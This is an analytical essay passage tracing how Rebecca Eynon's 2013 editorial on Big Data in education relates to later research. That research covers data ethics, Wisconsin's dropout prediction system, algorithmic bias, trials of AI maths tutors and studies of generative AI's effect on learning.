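The best sign by far that Eynon's editorial anticipated a later work is that the work develops her argument, by answering a question she asked or taking her reasoning further. A citation alone shows only that the later writers knew of the editorial. A shared concern is also weaker evidence if it was already common in 2013, a year after boyd and Crawford's paper came out.

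Eynon wrote or co-wrote much of the work that develops her questions. That work is therefore weak evidence that she influenced anyone else, but it helps to show what she meant. For example, her 2022 chapter on datafication repeats the editorial's list of hopes about efficiency, transparency, competitiveness and performance almost word for word. She uses the list there to describe how schools have responded to data, and she calls that response inadequate. This supports the view that in 2013 she was reporting other people's hopes.

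Eynon's editorial on Big Data bears on AI because the two share a history in education. Williamson and Eynon (2020), in *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education*, trace AI in education back to the tutoring programs of the 1960s and 1970s. After 2010, AI increasingly meant systems that learn from huge amounts of data, and its use in education became closely tied to learning analytics and educational data mining. The education company Pearson promoted big data and learning analytics before selling AI tutors, and the industry described both in terms of "personalized learning". So Eynon was early to question the data that much of this AI would depend on, though AI in education was already decades old when she wrote.

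### Ethics beyond privacy

*The Ethics of Using Digital Trace Data in Education*, a literature review that Eynon co-wrote, develops the question about ethics most clearly. Hakimi, Eynon and Murphy (2021) searched systematically for academic work on the subject and analysed 77 peer-reviewed studies. They recorded each study's type, research community and country of origin, and the kind of institution it concerned. They cite the 2013 editorial and a 2012 paper by Ferguson as early acknowledgements that digital data posed serious ethical challenges in education.

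The concerns fell into four areas: privacy, informed consent and data ownership; validity and integrity, including whether the data can support the conclusions drawn from them; how people make ethical decisions; and who is accountable for the results. The review found that, eight years after the editorial, evidence was still particularly lacking on preschool and school-aged children, who are the least able to refuse consent.

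Hakimi and colleagues also wanted researchers to use ethical theory explicitly, because different theories raise different objections. In the case of the thirteen-year-old doing her fractions homework, someone who thinks in terms of duties and rights will ask whether the platform may record her mistakes without telling her, however useful the records are, while someone who cares about consequences will ask whether she ends up better off. The review also quotes Clayton and Halliday, who say that schools prepare pupils for citizenship partly by mixing children from different social groups. Even with a perfect privacy policy, software that has each child work alone may weaken that mixing.

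Eynon's 2022 chapter cites the editorial, among other works, for the point that debates about data tend to become debates about legal and practical requirements, at the expense of what people value in education. Eynon regards privacy law, including the EU's data protection regulation, as extremely important but insufficient. Williamson, Potter and Eynon asked in a 2019 editorial, *New research problems and agendas in learning, media and technology*, whether some ethics frameworks were "ethics-washing", meaning that organisations adopt them to look responsible and avoid regulation.

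The law has since expanded beyond privacy. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or detect cheating in exams. It also bans most software that infers students' emotions. The Act regulates how schools may use automated graders but lets schools decide whether to use them. Many people shared Eynon's concerns by then, so the Act is not evidence that lawmakers were following her.

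### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin

The US state of Wisconsin offers a good test case for Eynon's question about research methods. From 2012 to 2023 the state's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including income and race, to estimate the risk of dropping out. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) explains that schools received a list of their pupils twice a year, with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

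Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, carried out the first large-scale evaluation of the system, using nearly a decade of its data and models. They found that it accurately sorted pupils by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the analysis could not reliably rule out that it had no benefit.

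As Charlton and colleagues had warned, even an accurate prediction from such a model does little unless somebody acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no set guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on how schools responded. A red label might have led to weekly tutoring in one school and to nothing in another. To find out whether the label itself helps, a researcher can compare pupils who scored just either side of the cut-off for red. These pupils are nearly identical apart from the label, so if it helps, more of those just inside the red group should graduate than their scores would suggest.

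Predicting outcomes for individual pupils may also have been the wrong approach. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data about whole schools or districts would predict dropout just as reliably. Suppose 95 of 100 pupils graduate at one school and 70 of 100 at another. A model that gives everyone at the first school a 95% chance and everyone at the second a 70% chance uses no data about individual pupils beyond their school, yet its percentages match the graduation rates. It also supports a different remedy, spending money on the second school. In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues say their argument holds even if individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists. They question how much such predictions add where inequality largely determines the outcome.

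Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*, cite experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure, though a school can improve attendance without changing how many pupils finish. Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argue that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long habit of stigmatising the "dropout". The Wisconsin study gives their argument some support, since a list of names can draw attention away from the school, but it doesn't show that the labels harmed anyone.

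The Wisconsin study raises the same concern as Eynon's editorial about what researchers can learn from data. But the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it was familiar well before 2013, so the study is weak evidence that her questions anticipated later work.

### Critics who use the data themselves

Eynon and Gillani's *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology* (2025) is a better candidate for work the questions anticipated. They ask whether researchers who criticise datafication should use machine learning and large datasets themselves. The paper doesn't cite the editorial, but it develops the advice in Eynon's talks that social scientists should learn data science and keep asking difficult questions.

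Eynon and Gillani discuss two projects. In the first, a team that included both of them analysed more than 800,000 parents' reviews of over 110,000 US schools. The language of the reviews correlated with schools' test scores, which track race and income, but not with how much pupils improved each year. A parent who chooses a school from its reviews may therefore learn more about who attends it than about how well it teaches. No one could read that many reviews, so the study is a good use of computation. But Eynon and Gillani criticise it for taking school choice as given and for measuring a school's quality by progress in test scores.

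The second project, still in progress when they wrote, uses algorithms to redraw school catchment areas in a large US district so that schools become less segregated. Some families from marginalised groups, whom earlier research suggested would benefit most, worried about losing specialised support at their current schools. Others wanted a fairer share of resources more than they wanted integration. An algorithm that only minimised segregation would have counted these families as benefiting. The team needed a large consultation to hear from them and qualitative work to understand their reasons.

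### What schools are for

On inequality, Eynon's 2022 chapter adds education philosopher Gert Biesta's account of what schools are for. Schools give pupils knowledge and skills (qualification), bring them into existing social, cultural and political orders (socialisation), and help them think and act independently (subjectification).

A fractions platform could help with the first and hinder the others. It may teach fractions well, though Eynon shares Selwyn's worry that whatever is easy to measure becomes the goal. A pupil it monitors constantly may come to accept monitoring everywhere. If software decides what she should attend to next, and no teacher responds to her work, she gets less practice in acting for herself. So Eynon thinks people should ask whether the result is educationally desirable even when scores rise. In her chapter she argues for these effects more than she measures them,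 and the claim about monitoring in later life would be very hard to test.

The chapter also discusses companies in more detail. Companies that build the systems can influence what pupils learn, and they have a commercial reason to standardise it because one product for everybody costs less. Schools that dislike the result can't easily vote out the people responsible. Pearson, for example, sells software to schools, provides analysis to governments and openly seeks a part in national policy debates.

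Eynon expects richer and poorer schools to use the same software differently. A well-staffed school can let teachers overrule its recommendations, while a poorer one may have to follow them. She also cites research on English primary schools that took children on the borderline of passing out of arts lessons for intensive phonics classes and treated a lower group as hopeless. Teachers did this without AI because of targets, but a system that sorts pupils every night would make it easier.

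Some of the inequality comes from algorithmic bias, in which an automated system systematically treats or serves some groups worse than others. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias: bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical limits, and bias that emerges when real users differ from the ones the designers imagined. The admissions program at St George's had the first kind. *Edtech Platforms from Below* (Bhatia, Arora and Gupta, 2024) gives an example of the third kind from low-income families in India. One student had worked hard to make her teachers proud, but cared less about learning once she realised that nobody at the online company BYJU'S cared what she learned.

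Eynon's 2024 chapter, *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalisation in education*, takes what its subtitle calls a socio-technical view, which considers the people and institutions around a system as well as its code. The 1996 framework had already taken a similar view, so algorithmic bias was a known problem before Eynon's 2013 editorial. Her contribution is to connect it with how schools sort pupils and what they hope to achieve.

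### AI tutors and gaps between students

Mayer-Schönberger's 2013 argument that most students will never have access to an Oxford tutorial now has some experimental support. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp, with about 500 students in Ghana. Both groups had the same lessons, but one could also use Rori on a phone for an hour a week during study hall. After a year, Rori had raised maths performance with an effect size of 0.36, roughly an extra year of learning. Some of that gain may come from the extra hour of maths rather than from Rori itself, but a school that can't afford tutors would probably still welcome it.

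*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved 76.4% of them, changing at most one or two characters. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Because a tutor read every message, the trial doesn't show what happens when a school has no tutor. AI may also help schools make better use of inexperienced staff. Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements* reports an OECD finding that pass rates rose by nine percentage points when inexperienced tutors had AI support, with smaller gains for experienced tutors.

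You can't tell from an average gain whether the gap between students grew or shrank. Suppose the stronger half of a class gains ten marks on a test and the weaker half gains four. The average gain is seven marks, but the gap between the halves has grown by six. Whether this is bad depends partly on which students are compared. If pupils in Ghana catch up with pupils in richer countries, global inequality falls even if inequality within their classrooms rises. It would be perverse to withhold a tutor from all of them because the classroom gap would grow, though a school could reasonably give the weaker half more of a teacher's time.

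Eynon's recent research suggests one reason why weaker students might gain less. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Practical principles for stakeholders*, from her project on technology in English secondary schools, reports that pupils with weaker traditional literacy often struggle with digital tools too. A tutor that works by text is demanding for a pupil who finds reading hard. The project concludes that technology very rarely compensates for inequities between schools and pupils, and can often make them worse. This is a strong claim to base on close observation of particular schools, and the Ghana result is some evidence against it. But observation can reveal problems that a trial's average would hide, such as a school where half the laptops don't work.

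### When the software can do the homework

In 2013 a critic of educational data could concentrate on what a system recorded about a pupil and how people used the record, but generative AI can also write the pupil's essay. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied how this affects learning with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about 70% of them did. All the students then took a test without AI, and about a week later they came back to take another test and write another essay, again without AI.

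Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. This is encouraging, since they had used an ordinary chatbot not designed for teaching. But everyone had the same limited time, so the experiment can't show what happens when students use AI to finish early and do something else, as they can in a course that lasts a whole term.

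The chat logs showed that 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them. The second group handed in better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when writing unaided a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, and 9% of the users is probably only about seven people, so this comparison is much weaker than the main result. Still, it illustrates a problem with relying on digital trace data. If the thirteen-year-old answers every fractions question correctly, her teacher can no longer be sure that she did the work rather than a chatbot. She might have learned nothing, even if the platform had her consent, kept the record secure and deleted it on time.

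Eynon (2025), in *Digital literacy on the curriculum is an opportunity*, supports teaching pupils to question what generative AI produces, including the economics and politics behind it. But she objects that this lets companies leave children to deal with the errors and biases in their products. She also wants better regulation, and rejects the idea that schools must prepare pupils for an inevitable AI future.

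Eynon's project made related points to a parliamentary inquiry into AI and educational technology in England. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New evidence submission* (2026) warns of widening inequality, limited evidence that many products work, and too little attention to the values built into them. It says the education community should decide how and why to use the technology. A head teacher choosing an AI tutor, for example, would need to ask who will help the pupils who can't use it well, and what the school wants pupils to be able to do without it.
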